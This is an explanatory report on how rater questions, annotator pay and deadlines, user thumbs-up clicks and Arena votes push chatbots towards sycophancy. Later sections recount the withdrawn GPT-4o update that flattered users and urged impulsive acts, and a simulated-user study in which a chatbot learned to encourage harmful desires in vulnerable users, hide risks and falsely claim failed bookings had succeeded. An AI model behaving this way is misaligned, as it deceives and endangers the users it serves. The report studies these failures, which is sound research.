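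Three groups of nine people answered different questions: "Which path do you prefer?", "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", and "Which path reflects better decision-making?" Asking about immediate outcomes moved choices slightly towards the paths with more points. Asking about decision-making had an effect too small to distinguish from chance.

Wording can also have unintended effects. In a version of the game with unpredictable tunnels, the researchers asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to get people to consider where the vehicle ended up as well as the points it had collected. The only statistically significant shift was towards rewarding good decisions, which a different question was meant to encourage.

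Training people had larger effects. Groups of ten learned to calculate either the points or the quality of the decisions, and practised with feedback before rating. Their choices moved clearly towards the criterion they had learned. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues repeated the training and then switched participants to an unfamiliar game, only the simpler criterion, counting points, carried over. The researchers suspect that the harder criterion had tired participants.

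People's choices also followed a criterion more closely when the screen showed each route's score under that criterion, even though nobody had told them to use the score.

Chat raters face a roughly similar contrast between how pleasant an answer is to read and how well it serves the user later. Asking which answer they like might draw their attention to how pleasant it is, while asking which gives better advice might draw it to how well the answer serves the user. But the players in the experiment knew what every move was worth, and chat raters often don't know which answer is right. The experiment shows that the wording of a question can matter, but not how much it would affect pandering.

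### Pairs, scales and ties

Companies must also decide whether raters choose between two answers or score each one separately. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) collected both kinds of judgment on the same answers, using a seven-point scale and paired choices with an "equal" option. The two methods gave different results in almost 60% of 500 comparisons. They produced opposite winners in only 14% of the comparisons, while in another 45% one method produced a tie and the other a winner.

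It is unclear whether comparing answers in pairs or scoring them separately does more for accuracy. Bansal and colleagues report in their abstract that people favoured accuracy when comparing pairs and dense answers when scoring them separately. But in an example they discuss, people who compared the pair chose the denser answer, while those who scored the answers separately marked it down for being dense and not following the task.

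Paired choices pick up smaller differences than ratings on a scale do. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), annotators consistently preferred one answer in 45.5% of the pairs whose answers had the same score on a five-point scale. If two answers are equally accurate, a more agreeable tone may decide the choice.

But raters who compare two answers can learn from the pair that a claim is in dispute. If one answer endorses the brain myth and the other corrects it, the rater knows that at least one is wrong, which scoring the endorsement alone wouldn't reveal. These studies compare the two formats in general; they don't count how often raters rewarded pandering under each.

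Higher agreement among raters wouldn't prove that one rating format is better than another, because raters who share a taste for flattery would also agree with one another. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) found that annotators agreed more when they compared pairs than when they gave separate scores, but they were judging aesthetics, where there are no correct answers to check their judgments against.

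A rating screen can let raters mark a tie or force them to choose. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) shows mathematically that if people sometimes see no difference, leaving out the tie option distorts the strength of preference that a reward model learns. In an invented example of how this could affect pandering, 22 of 100 raters prefer the agreeing answer, 18 prefer the correction, and 60 see no difference.

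| What the 60 undecided raters do | Share choosing agreement | Reward gap |
|---|---|---|
| Declare a tie, which the developers discard | 55% | 0.20 |
| Make a forced choice and split evenly | 52% | 0.08 |
| Make a forced choice, 60% of them for agreement | 58% | 0.32 |

A forced choice hides part of the bias towards pleasing answers if undecided raters pick at random, and adds to it if they lean towards the pleasing answer. Nobody has established which of these happens with pandering. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) found a median tie rate of 11.4% across pairs of models in Chatbot Arena, with more ties between models of similar quality.

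A rater who can't tell which answer is better isn't necessarily judging them equally good. An option to decline would keep guesses based on tone out of the data. *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) describes a screen with both a tie button and a "both bad / cannot judge" button. Its annotators also saw a reference answer, and could consider fluency and politeness only if the two answers were otherwise equal.

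*Improving Annotation Quality* (Beck, 2025), a dissertation on how people label data, notes that annotators may use a "don't know" option to avoid any decision that feels slightly doubtful, and that the option's value remains unclear. If annotators skip all the difficult claims, the reward model also gets little feedback on the subjects where a chatbot can most easily mislead people.

### Order, conversation and voice

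In an old psychology experiment that Wu describes, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings. They chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost, and none gave position as a reason. Position has a weaker effect on people who rate chatbots. Annotators for *HelpSteer2-Preference* favoured the second answer by about five percentage points, though stronger models may have written more of the second answers. *PRISM-X* (2026) presented four answers in random order and found a mild bias towards those on the right.

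Raters' bias towards answers in one position could favour pandering only if pleasing answers appeared there more often. Randomising the order prevents this on average, although it makes individual raters look less consistent.

Beck and colleagues found that annotators judged a tweet less hateful when it followed a more hateful one. Similarly, a mildly flattering answer might seem restrained after several gushing ones, but nobody appears to have tested this. They also found that labels changed depending on whether two questions about a tweet appeared on one screen or two, so even a separate question about accuracy could give different results in different layouts.

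Rating screens also differ in how much of the conversation they show. Suppose a user plans to spend all their savings on a café. The chatbot first warns that the plan is too risky, but after the user complains twice, it calls the plan bold and promising. A rater who sees only the last message may find it warm and reasonable, because the screen leaves out the earlier messages, which show that the chatbot changed its verdict without new evidence.

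*FIGS* (2026) notes that automatic scorers can miss when a chatbot backs down under pressure if they grade one reply at a time. Human raters who see only one reply would lack the same evidence. Longer excerpts might not always help, because a rater who has read the user's hopes and complaints may sympathise more with the user. *InterMT* (2025) collected human judgments of both single turns and whole conversations that mixed text and images, but did not compare how often the two kinds of judgment rewarded pandering.

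Hearing answers instead of reading them can also change the ratings. In *Same Words, Different Judgments*, Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026) had 94 people rate pairs of answers to 100 prompts. About half read the answers, and the rest heard a synthetic voice speak the same words. The two groups preferred the same answer for only 53 prompts, about as many as expected by chance. Many pairs had close ratings, however, so two groups of readers might also have disagreed on some of them. Readers and listeners agreed more often when the ratings were further apart.

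Longer answers received higher ratings in both text and audio, but the effect was about 40% larger in text. When people explained their choices, readers mentioned detail more often, while listeners more often mentioned the user and help. A soothing voice might therefore make approval more attractive, or it might soften a correction. Broukhim and colleagues can't show which, because they chose harmless prompts and did not record whether the answers pandered.

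### Rating for oneself or for someone else

On the rating screen, a company can ask raters which answer they would like to receive, which one the user would like, or which one meets the company's standard. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes three roles raters can have when they answer such questions. They can extend the designers' judgment, provide evidence about some fact, or decide on their own authority as representatives of the public.

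Whether a vote for a pleasing answer is a mistake depends on the rater's role. If the designers want false claims corrected, a rater acting for them makes a mistake by choosing an answer that endorses one. That choice is also poor evidence of whether the claim is true. But if raters have authority over how a chatbot should sound, a vote for a gentler tone is legitimate. A single question about which answer is better mixes these roles, so designers can't tell from the label whether the rater was judging the facts or expressing a preference.

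Raters may also answer differently depending on what they think the ratings are for. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite experiments in which people overrode their own judgments to teach a system the norms they wanted it to have. Telling raters that their choices will train a chatbot might therefore make them stricter about flattery than they would be as users, though those experiments were not about flattery.

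Broukhim and colleagues had new readers score answers that the original PRISM participants had already scored in their own chats. The two groups' average scores differed by only 0.4 points out of 100. This suggests that people aren't generally more generous when they rate their own conversations, at least on harmless subjects. But the original participants could have scored agreement higher and correction lower than the new readers did and still had a similar average, so the comparison doesn't test whether people favour agreement more when the false belief is their own.

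## How do pay, deadlines and instructions change what annotators reward?

Working conditions may keep annotators from rewarding the accurate answer even when they want to. Employers may not pay for the time it takes to check answers, and a reviewer may then judge an annotator's label against the reviewer's own opinion. Workers' accounts and leaked documents describe these conditions in some detail. But nobody appears to have varied annotators' pay or deadlines and counted how often they then chose a pandering answer, so the link to pandering is an inference from economic theory and from experiments on other tasks.

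### What the work involves

*Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) describes how OpenAI's contractors rate answers to real ChatGPT conversations. A contractor reads the user's prompt, summarises what the user seems to want, and then rates and criticises several answers. Sometimes the contractor also sees a summary of the user's past conversations and circumstances. Under one guide, answers should give accurate help in a style that is "clear, natural and appropriately warm". Other documents show contractors training ChatGPT to be less sycophantic, so annotation can also reduce pandering.

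According to Search Engine Land's *Google search quality raters shift focus to chatbot response rating*, Google contractors in the days of Bard, the company's first public chatbot, had between 60 seconds and several minutes to choose the better of two answers. Some said they guessed on technical subjects because they had no time to look anything up. In the Guardian's *How thousands of 'overworked, underpaid' humans train Google's AI to seem smart* (September 2025), a contractor at the outsourcing firm GlobalLogic said her time per task had shrunk from 30 minutes to 15, in which she had to read, check and rate about 500 words. Another had to enter details of chemotherapy for bladder cancer, a subject she knew little about.

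GlobalLogic's contractors could once skip prompts that needed specialist knowledge. Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers* reports that new guidance in December 2024 told them not to. They were to "rate the parts of the prompt you understand" and add a note that they lacked expertise. Google replied that raters also judge style and format, which is true, but the effect on the model depends on how the company combines these judgments. If a rater scores a medical answer highly for its tone and layout, and the company treats that score as a rating of the whole answer, the model isn't penalized for a dangerous mistake.

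Google also told Engadget that the ratings "do not directly impact our algorithms" but help it measure how well its systems work. It gave the Guardian a similar reply. If that is true, Google doesn't train Gemini on these labels the way OpenAI trained InstructGPT. Ratings can still influence a model if the company uses them to choose between versions. Suppose hurried raters give slightly higher scores to the more agreeable of two versions, and the company releases the one with the higher average. The more agreeable version would then reach users even though no reward model learned from the ratings. Google's reply doesn't rule this out.

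*Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a 2025 survey of 160 American data workers by the union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, contains the widest set of complaints. Of the 69% whose jobs set an estimated time for each task, more than half thought it was often too short to do the task accurately. Almost half of all respondents said that, several times a week or more, they received tasks they weren't adequately trained for. Only 14% said the standards for keeping their job were completely clear. One fact-checker described three or four revisions of the instructions in quick succession.

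These percentages don't describe annotators in general. The organisers recruited through social media and worker networks, which probably attracted people with grievances, and the respondents included content moderators and search raters as well as people who rate chatbots.

Pay is also hard to establish. Survey respondents reported a median of $15 an hour. The median rate advertised on the job board *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs* (AITraining.jobs, 2026) was $50 on 5 December 2026. The board includes work for programmers and other specialists, and advertised rates are a poor guide to earnings when tasks run out. Two thirds of the survey's respondents spent at least three hours a week waiting for tasks, and only 30% were paid for that time.

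### Paying for speed

A flat fee per task rewards haste. Suppose each comparison pays $1. An annotator who skims both answers in 2 minutes earns $30 an hour, while one who spends 10 minutes checking them earns $6.

Paying only for correct labels wouldn't solve this, even if the company could identify them. Suppose the skimmer is right 60% of the time and the checker 90%. The skimmer would still earn $18 an hour and the checker $5.40. To make checking pay better, the company would have to deduct more than about $1.11 for every wrong label. Both annotators would then earn less than $5 an hour, so the company would also have to raise the fee.

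Hourly pay gives annotators no financial reason to rush, but a time limit can create one. A contractor for the outsourcing firm Telus told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that reviewing a video might take 10 minutes, but the company would pay for only the 5 minutes it had allotted. At $15 an hour, the effective rate would fall to $7.50. A former contractor for Outlier, a platform for AI training work, described tasks that expired after an hour and then paid nothing.

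These incentives affect how often annotators check the answers they compare. In the earlier calculation, raising the share of checked pairs from one in five to two in five reversed what the chatbot learned. Deadlines and piece rates could plausibly change the share by that much. It is less certain that haste favours agreement in particular. Someone who skims relies on tone and polish, and an agreeable answer usually has a pleasant tone, but a correction can be polished too.

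Some annotators have AI do their work, which is faster than skimming. *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) reports that several OpenAI contractors lost their jobs for this. A label produced this way may reflect a chatbot's preferences, including any preference for pandering, while the company believes it reflects a person's judgment.

### Paying for agreement

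When there is no answer key, a company may check annotators' answers against one another. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists agreement between annotators among the established measures of quality. Agreement is useful evidence as long as annotators judge independently, but paying them to agree gives them a reason not to judge independently.

Suppose a company pays 50 cents whenever an annotator's choice matches that of a randomly chosen colleague. The annotator knows that the correction is right but expects 60% of colleagues to pick the pleasing answer. The annotator can therefore expect to earn 30 cents on average for picking the pleasing answer, which they know is worse, and 20 cents for picking the correction.

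If all the annotators reason like this, they all pick the pleasing answer, and an expected majority of 60% becomes unanimous. This can happen even if the expectation is wrong and, say, only 30% would have picked that answer on their own. The company would see perfect agreement and might conclude that its data were excellent.

The economist Canice Prendergast analysed a similar problem in *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (1993). In his model, a worker investigates a question and reports to a manager, who also has some information about it. The manager can't observe how hard the worker tried, and can only judge the report against their own impression. Paying more for reports close to that impression makes the worker investigate, because the truth is a good guide to what the manager will have seen. But if the worker has some idea of the manager's opinion, the same payment encourages them to slant the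 report towards that opinion.

Stronger incentives therefore produce more effort but less honesty, so the firm may do better with weaker ones. In the model, paying for agreement does no harm when a worker has no idea what the manager thinks, because the worker can do no better than report their own findings. But annotators can often use the guidelines and earlier feedback to guess what a reviewer wants.

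Some workers describe this kind of pressure. A former Outlier contractor with expertise in business told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that a reviewer without that expertise had marked down their work, and that managers preferred more output to a proper appeal. One of the Guardian's sources said that when two raters disagreed, they met to reach consensus, and the more domineering one bullied the other into changing their answers. Annotators also have reason to fear a bad review. Of the survey's respondents, 31% had been suspended, usually without pay. Goreja (2025) reports in *Over 200 Google AI raters laid off* that more than 200 contractors working on Google's AI products lost their jobs without warning.

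These accounts are evidence of pressure to conform, which isn't always pressure to reward flattery. An annotator who expects reviewers to be strict about false claims does best by being strict too. Conformity promotes pandering only if annotators believe their colleagues or reviewers prefer pleasing answers, and researchers don't seem to have surveyed annotators about this.

### Gold questions and bonuses

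A company can avoid relying on colleagues' opinions by mixing in gold questions, which are tasks with known answers. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) tested them on 90 people recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research. Each person chose the safer answer in each of nine pairs. Two of the pairs were gold questions, and anyone who got both right received a bonus worth half the base pay.

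Half of the participants saw the two gold questions in the same format as all the others. The other half saw them with an added instruction telling them which answer to select. Survey researchers often use such instructions to catch people who aren't reading. The table shows percent accuracy on the seven remaining questions.

| Type of gold question | Passed both | Failed at least one |
|---|---|---|
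| Looked like the others | 92.2 | 81.1 |
| Contained an instruction | 90.3 | 83.3 |

The disguised questions separated careful annotators from careless ones somewhat better than the instructed checks did, with a gap of 11.1 points against 7.0. That difference is small for groups of 45 people who each answered seven other questions. One instructed check also told participants to select an answer that recommended humiliating a former partner on social media, although their task was to choose the safer answer. Some people may have failed that check because they took the task seriously.

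Liu and colleagues offered every participant the bonus, so they had no comparison group to show whether it made anyone more careful. People who passed may simply have been better at the task. The experiment also didn't test pandering, because participants judged safety.

Two gold questions are also too few, since someone who guesses passes both a quarter of the time. With ten, a guesser would pass them all about once in a thousand attempts. Liu and colleagues recommend between a few tens and a hundred, partly because annotators can learn to recognise a small set.

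They find gold questions by picking the pairs on which an existing reward model is most certain which answer people prefer. This is cheap, and on most of the datasets they tried, the reward model agreed with the human label on more than 90% of its most certain pairs. But if some of the model's most certain predictions favour pandering answers, the company could be paying annotators to choose those answers. The method also tends to select easy questions, which an annotator can answer correctly while still rewarding subtle flattery elsewhere. The researchers suggest that human experts filter the candidate questions. To test for pandering, the experts would have to include pairs in which the friendlier answer endorses a mistake, and others in which agreement is warranted, so that annotators couldn't pass by always choosing the more critical answer.

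### How annotators respond to monitoring

Annotators know that some of their questions are gold questions, included to test them. Suppose they earn a bonus for getting 80% of these right. If there are only a few, a careful annotator aims well above 80% in case of bad luck. As the number grows, luck matters less, and the annotator can make less effort and aim just above 80%.

Liu and colleagues worked out what this does to the uncertainty over who gets the bonus. If annotators always put in the same effort, the uncertainty would shrink exponentially with the number of gold questions, $n$. When annotators adjust their effort to the test, it shrinks only in proportion to:

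$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n \log n}}$$

Increasing the number of questions from 25 to 100 therefore cuts the uncertainty by a little more than half. Under the exponential rule, the same increase would have reduced an uncertainty of 10% to 0.01%.

In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu and colleagues show mathematically that steadily raising pay with measured quality works better than an all-or-nothing bonus. They calculate how far each leaves the company from the ideal case, in which it could observe quality directly. With steadily rising pay, four times as many checks cut this shortfall to a quarter. With the all-or-nothing bonus, the shortfall shrinks at the slower rate described earlier. Under rising pay, extra care always earns something, even for an annotator who is safely above the bonus threshold. The results assume that annotators weigh pay against effort, and the exact shortfall depends on how informative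 each check is.

The same researchers propose measuring an annotator's care with repeated pairs, which need no answer key. Suppose an annotator judges a fraction $\eta$ of pairs carefully, guesses on the rest, and always repeats a careful judgment. The two choices match with probability:

$$\eta^2 + \frac{1 - \eta^2}{2} = \frac{1 + \eta^2}{2}$$

Someone who is careful 80% of the time gives the same answer on 82% of repeats, and someone careful half the time does so on about 63%. Real preferences are less stable than these figures imply, so a careful annotator would also fail some repeats. Like other consistency checks, this one can't detect an annotator who consistently prefers flattery.

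### Paying for honest opinions

Peer-prediction payments also compare annotators with one another, but try to make honesty the most profitable strategy. The best known is the Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec proposed in 2004. Each person gives their own answer and also predicts what share of the others will choose each option. The method then rewards answers that are more common than people predicted. Leaving aside a separate payment for accurate predictions, the score for choosing option $k$ is:

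$$\ln \frac{\text{actual share choosing } k}{\text{average predicted share for } k}$$

The average here is a geometric mean. Suppose everyone predicts that 70% of annotators will pick the pleasing answer, but only 60% do. Choosing the pleasing answer scores $\ln(0.6/0.7)$, or −0.15, while choosing the correction scores $\ln(0.4/0.3)$, or 0.29, even though fewer annotators chose it. Paying annotators to match their colleagues would have favoured the pleasing answer.

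The method works because people reasonably treat their own reaction as evidence about other people's. Suppose that 80% of annotators favour corrections in half of all pools and 40% do in the other half, and that nobody knows which kind of pool they are in. Someone who favours corrections should estimate that 67% of colleagues do too, while someone who favours pleasing answers should estimate 50%. The average prediction falls between these figures, so a person who favours corrections expects that preference to be more common than predicted and does best by reporting it. By the same reasoning, someone who favours pleasing answers also does best by answering honestly.

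That is also the method's main limit as a remedy for pandering, because it pays people to report their real opinion, whatever it is. If annotators predict that 70% will pick the pleasing answer and 75% sincerely do, the pleasing answer earns the higher score. A company that wants accuracy would have to ask which answer is accurate, and even then annotators who sincerely believe a myth would be answering honestly. The guarantee also requires many annotators per question who start from the same general expectations and expect each other to be honest.

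*Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency* (Dasgupta and Ghosh, 2013) proposed a way to stop annotators from earning money by always giving the same answer. The scheme pays two people for agreeing on the same task and deducts the agreement expected by chance, estimated from their answers to different tasks. Two people who always click the left-hand answer would agree just as often on different tasks, so the deduction would cancel their reward for agreeing.

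But annotators could still earn money by always picking the friendlier answer. If the screen shuffles the answers, the friendlier one appears on the left about half the time. Two annotators who follow this rule would therefore choose the same side on every shared task but on only about half of the unrelated ones, as if they had both examined the answers closely. Friendliness is easy to coordinate on because it is quick to see and most people would recognise it. Gold questions could catch annotators who use this rule if some included a friendly but false answer.

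### How instructions and feedback shape annotators

Annotators also learn on the job what counts as a good answer. In the driving-game experiment by Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, people who practised applying a criterion and received feedback shifted their preferences clearly towards it. OpenAI's instructions to reduce sycophancy could work the same way, but no one has published a measurement of how much they changed contractors' choices.

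Instructions to avoid rewarding sycophancy can also lead annotators to reward unwarranted disagreement. Suppose 80% of users' claims are true, and an annotator who can't check them always prefers an answer that disputes the claim to one that accepts it. The annotator will choose wrongly 80% of the time. Guidelines need to distinguish pandering from warranted agreement, and annotators need enough time and knowledge to apply the distinction.

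Frequent revisions to the guide cause a different problem if the company pools labels from before and after a change. Suppose 60% of annotators chose the warmer answer under the old guide and 40% do under the new one. If each guide produced half of the labels, the pooled labels split evenly and the reward model learns no preference, even though most annotators favored one answer under each guide.

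Knowing that an AI will learn from their choices can change what people choose. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024), in *The Consequences of AI Training on Human Decision-Making*, had people play the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or refuses. If the other player refuses, both get nothing. Participants who knew that their decisions would train an AI refused unfair offers more often, giving up money to teach it fairness. They kept doing this in a later session, after the training had ended.

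Professional annotators know that they are training or testing an AI, so their labels may record how they think a chatbot should behave, which may differ from how they would want it to treat them. That could make them stricter about flattery, or more lenient if they think a chatbot should be kind. The experiment measured a change in fairness, so any effect on pandering is a guess.

### Strain and shared bias

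Working conditions might also affect annotators' judgment through their mood. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) hypothesize that annotators under prolonged strain come to prefer answers that offer immediate emotional acknowledgment and unconditional validation. The hypothesis is untested, but they propose a way to test it.

Evidence of strain among data workers comes mostly from people who moderate violent or abusive content, not from people who compare chatbot answers, though some firms do both kinds of work. In the survey by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, 70% of respondents said their employer had asked them to sign a consent form for sensitive content, and 62% said it offered no mental health support. These findings make strain plausible among annotators but don't show that it changes their labels.

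If strain did push labels in one direction, collecting more of them wouldn't remove the effect. Let $p_0$ be the usual chance of preferring the more validating answer, $f$ the share of labels that people give under strain, and $\delta$ the change that strain causes. The overall share is:

$$\bar{p} = p_0 + f\delta$$

In one of the paper's invented examples, strain affects 20% of labels and raises the preference for validation in those labels by 15 points, which turns an even split into 53% for validation. The random error is about 1.6 points with 1,000 independent labels and about 0.16 points with 100,000. Careless clicks and personal quirks push in both directions and largely cancel, but strain pushes the labels it affects in the same direction. With more labels, the company therefore gets a more precise estimate that is still about 3 points too high.

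The 3-point shift creates a reward gap of 0.12. With uniform scores and $\beta = 10$, that gap would raise the share of validating answers from 30% to 59%.

People who work under the same conditions may also give similar answers, which makes the shift harder to detect. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk calculate that 1,000 annotators in groups of 200, with a modest correlation of 0.1 within each group, provide only as much information as 48 independent annotators. This raises the random error to about 7 points, which could easily hide a 3-point shift. The same calculation applies when a misleading guideline or a tight deadline affects everyone.

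The most direct test would be to follow the same annotators over time and see whether their preference for validating answers grows as they read more distressing material. The test would have to control for changes in the prompts, since a distressed user may deserve more comfort than someone asking about tax. Only the companies and their contractors hold the records needed. The effect might just as well run the other way, with exhausted annotators losing patience with gushing answers and marking them down.

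## What happens when users' own clicks and votes become the training signal?

Chatbot users' clicks and Arena visitors' votes cost a company very little, and they come from people who actually wanted the answer. But the person who rates a pandering answer is also the person it pleases. OpenAI used such clicks as part of the training for the GPT-4o update it withdrew in April 2025.

### The GPT-4o update

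GPT-4o was then ChatGPT's default model, and OpenAI updated it every few months. For the April update, its developers combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, because each had looked beneficial in separate tests. One change added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks to the other signals that scored answers during reinforcement learning.

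The combined model generally did well on offline evaluations, which use prepared test prompts. The small number of users who tried it in an A/B test also seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers who chat with each model before release said it felt slightly off, but none explicitly reported sycophancy, and some were more concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but none of its pre-release checks measured it. The company decided the users' approval outweighed the testers' unease.

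The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from early usage and feedback that something was wrong. It changed the model's system prompt that night to limit the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

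OpenAI has first-hand knowledge of these events, so there is little reason to doubt its account. It was less certain about the cause. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. In a longer account on 2 May, OpenAI gave an "early assessment" that each change may have contributed. It believed that the changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that the clicks had "likely" amplified the shift. It had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect. Neither account compares the model with one trained without the clicks, so neither shows how much the clicks mattered.

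Some invented numbers show how the explanation could work. Suppose the primary reward scores pandering 0.3 points below a correction, while the click-based reward scores it 0.5 points above. If the clicks receive a share $w$ of the total weight, the reward gap is:

$$-0.3\,(1-w) + 0.5\,w = 0.8\,w - 0.3$$

With uniform scores and $\beta = 10$, training on the primary reward alone cuts pandering from 30% to 2%. If clicks receive a quarter of the weight, pandering falls only to 14%, and if they receive half, it rises to 54%. Several small changes could add up in the same way, even if each looked harmless when tested separately.

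The A/B test was poorly suited to catching the problem. OpenAI's A/B tests track thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, preferences between answers shown side by side, and how much people use the model. A model trained to get thumbs-up clicks should do well on a test that counts them, whether it gets them by being useful or by pandering.

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy to its pre-release checks and to block a release over problems with a model's behaviour even when the A/B results look good. It also said it would give hands-on testing more weight and let volunteers try some models early. Its first statement included a plan to base training more on users' long-term satisfaction. This should help when users later discover that advice was bad, as when a business plan fails. It would help less when the chatbot has convinced a user that a quarrel was entirely the other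 person's fault, because that user may stay satisfied.

### An experiment with simulated users

Five months before the update, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024) tested the effects of training a chatbot on user feedback. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot that Meta had already trained for safety. Other language models played the users and rated its answers. In each round, the researchers trained the chatbot to make its best-rated conversations more likely and its worst-rated ones less likely, then collected new conversations with the updated version.

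The table shows the four kinds of conversation they used.

| Situation | What the simulated users rewarded | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| A user tells a chatbot therapist about a harmful desire, such as taking drugs | Support for the desire | To encourage it, sometimes with practical advice |
| A user wants to book a ticket, but the booking tool fails | Hearing nothing about an error | To claim success or talk the user out of booking |
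| A user wonders whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | A pleasant experience after trying it | To leave out the risks |
| A user's question reveals a political opinion | Strong agreement | To agree with even extreme opinions |

The harmful habits appeared within a few rounds. In the therapy conversations, the researchers then made only some users "gameable", meaning harmful answers could win their approval. The rest rewarded sound advice. Each user had a short background text with hints about how dependent or independent they were. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful desires while giving nearly everyone else appropriate advice. Williams and colleagues report that this still happened when nothing in the text showed that these users were gullible.

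A small minority can have this effect because training rewards a chatbot for suiting its answer to the user. Suppose gameable users give encouragement +1 and sound advice −1, and all other users do the reverse. If 2% of users are gameable, a chatbot that treats everyone alike does best by giving sound advice, which earns an average of 0.96. A chatbot that can recognise gameable users earns 1 from everyone by encouraging them and giving the other users sound advice. This raises the average by only 0.04, but for each gameable user, encouragement earns two points more than sound advice.

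For the same reason, a company that watches only averages could miss the problem. After training with 2% gameable users, the chatbot scored no worse than before on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity.

The remedies Williams and colleagues tried only partly worked. Adding ordinary safety examples, up to three quarters of the training data, did little to reduce the harmful advice but improved the chatbot's scores on the standard tests. Using GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. In the booking task, however, the chatbot stopped falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded and more often steered users away from booking at all, which is harder to detect.

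All of these answers were rated by simulated users, and the researchers decided what those users would reward. The experiment therefore shows how a model learns to exploit bad feedback, but it doesn't measure how much bad feedback real users give. The researchers repeated the main result with Google's Gemma 2 models of up to 27 billion parameters, still with simulated users. The GPT-4o update is the closest real case, but OpenAI described a general shift towards pandering rather than pandering only to susceptible users.

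Targeting is still a particular risk of user feedback, because the chatbot often has information about the person who will rate it, whereas it usually has none about a paid annotator. A stored profile could provide the necessary cues, and profiles increased inappropriate agreement in the experiment by Bhattacharjee and colleagues.

### How votes shape models

Arena uses the Bradley-Terry model to rank chatbots from its visitors' votes. The model gives each chatbot one score rather than scoring individual answers, and it counts a win against a strong opponent for more than a win against a weak one. On Arena's scale, which resembles chess ratings, a chatbot with a 100-point lead should win about 64% of the votes that pick a winner.

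A high rank on Arena is good publicity. In 2026 the site reported more than 10 million monthly users and 82 million votes in total. Developers can also use it to improve their models before release. Under the rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, a company may test several unreleased versions of a model under anonymous labels, and it receives conversation data from those tests. If it releases the version with the most votes, it has applied best-of-N sampling to whole models.

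Votes can also train models directly. In October 2026, Arena described training an image generator on 5 million votes, which moved it up to second place in the site's image ranking.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, argued that this system favoured large companies. They found that Meta tested 27 private versions on the site before releasing Llama 4. They also showed that a model trained partly on Arena data won 49.9% of comparisons on a related benchmark, up from 23.5% without it. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes in the ranking.

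Arena replied that any company may test multiple versions. It also said that the benchmark does not show a gain among real voters, because it uses an AI judge. Arena calculated that picking the best of 50 versions after 3,000 votes adds only about 11 points, enough to win 51.6% of votes instead of 50%, and said that this advantage disappears as new votes arrive.

That calculation shows that, with enough versions, one will score well by chance. Pandering is a different problem, because a version that voters really do prefer keeps its advantage when new votes arrive. According to The Decoder, Arena's operators call it "a positive thing" if testing helps models suit millions of people's preferences. This is true to the extent that voters reward better answers, but Arena's voters also favoured agreement with invalid moral claims, at least by one automatic grader's count.

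### The Llama 4 dispute

The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025) reports that Maverick, one of the Llama 4 models Meta released in April 2025, quickly took second place on the site. But the version voters had tried was not the one Meta released to the public. The site's operators wrote in a statement, quoted by Willison (2025), that Meta should have made it clearer that the tested version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference".

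Meta answered that it experiments with many versions. According to heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*, the site did not specifically forbid customised models, and Meta had labelled this one "Experimental". AINews reports that the public version ranked below several older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, when the site tested it.

The operators also published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's contests. Its answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons, according to The Decoder. The dispute is good evidence that tuning a model for votes can raise its rank, but weak evidence about pandering, because a long, cheerful answer can still correct the user. Researchers could use the published contests to check how often the experimental version endorsed voters' mistakes and whether those answers won.

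The current rules are stricter. A company that wants an early ranking for an unreleased model must confirm in writing that it will release that same model. If it releases a different version, Arena removes the model until it can retest it.

### Correcting the votes

Arena's staff also try to separate the substance of an answer from its presentation. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, introduced a correction called style control. For length alone, it works like this:

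$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(s_A - s_B + \gamma z\big), \qquad z = \frac{L_A - L_B}{L_A + L_B}$$

$s_A$ and $s_B$ are the two chatbots' scores, $L_A$ and $L_B$ are the lengths of their answers, and $\gamma$ measures how strongly voters favour length. Dividing by the total length makes the difference between 20 and 40 words count for much more than the difference between 500 and 520. The full version also accounts for headings, bold text and lists, but length had the largest effect. With the correction, GPT-4o-mini fell in the ranking and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose.

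In 2025 Arena extended the method to emojis and tone, using a language model to classify each answer's tone. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. The experimental version of Maverick dropped in the ranking once the correction included tone and emojis.

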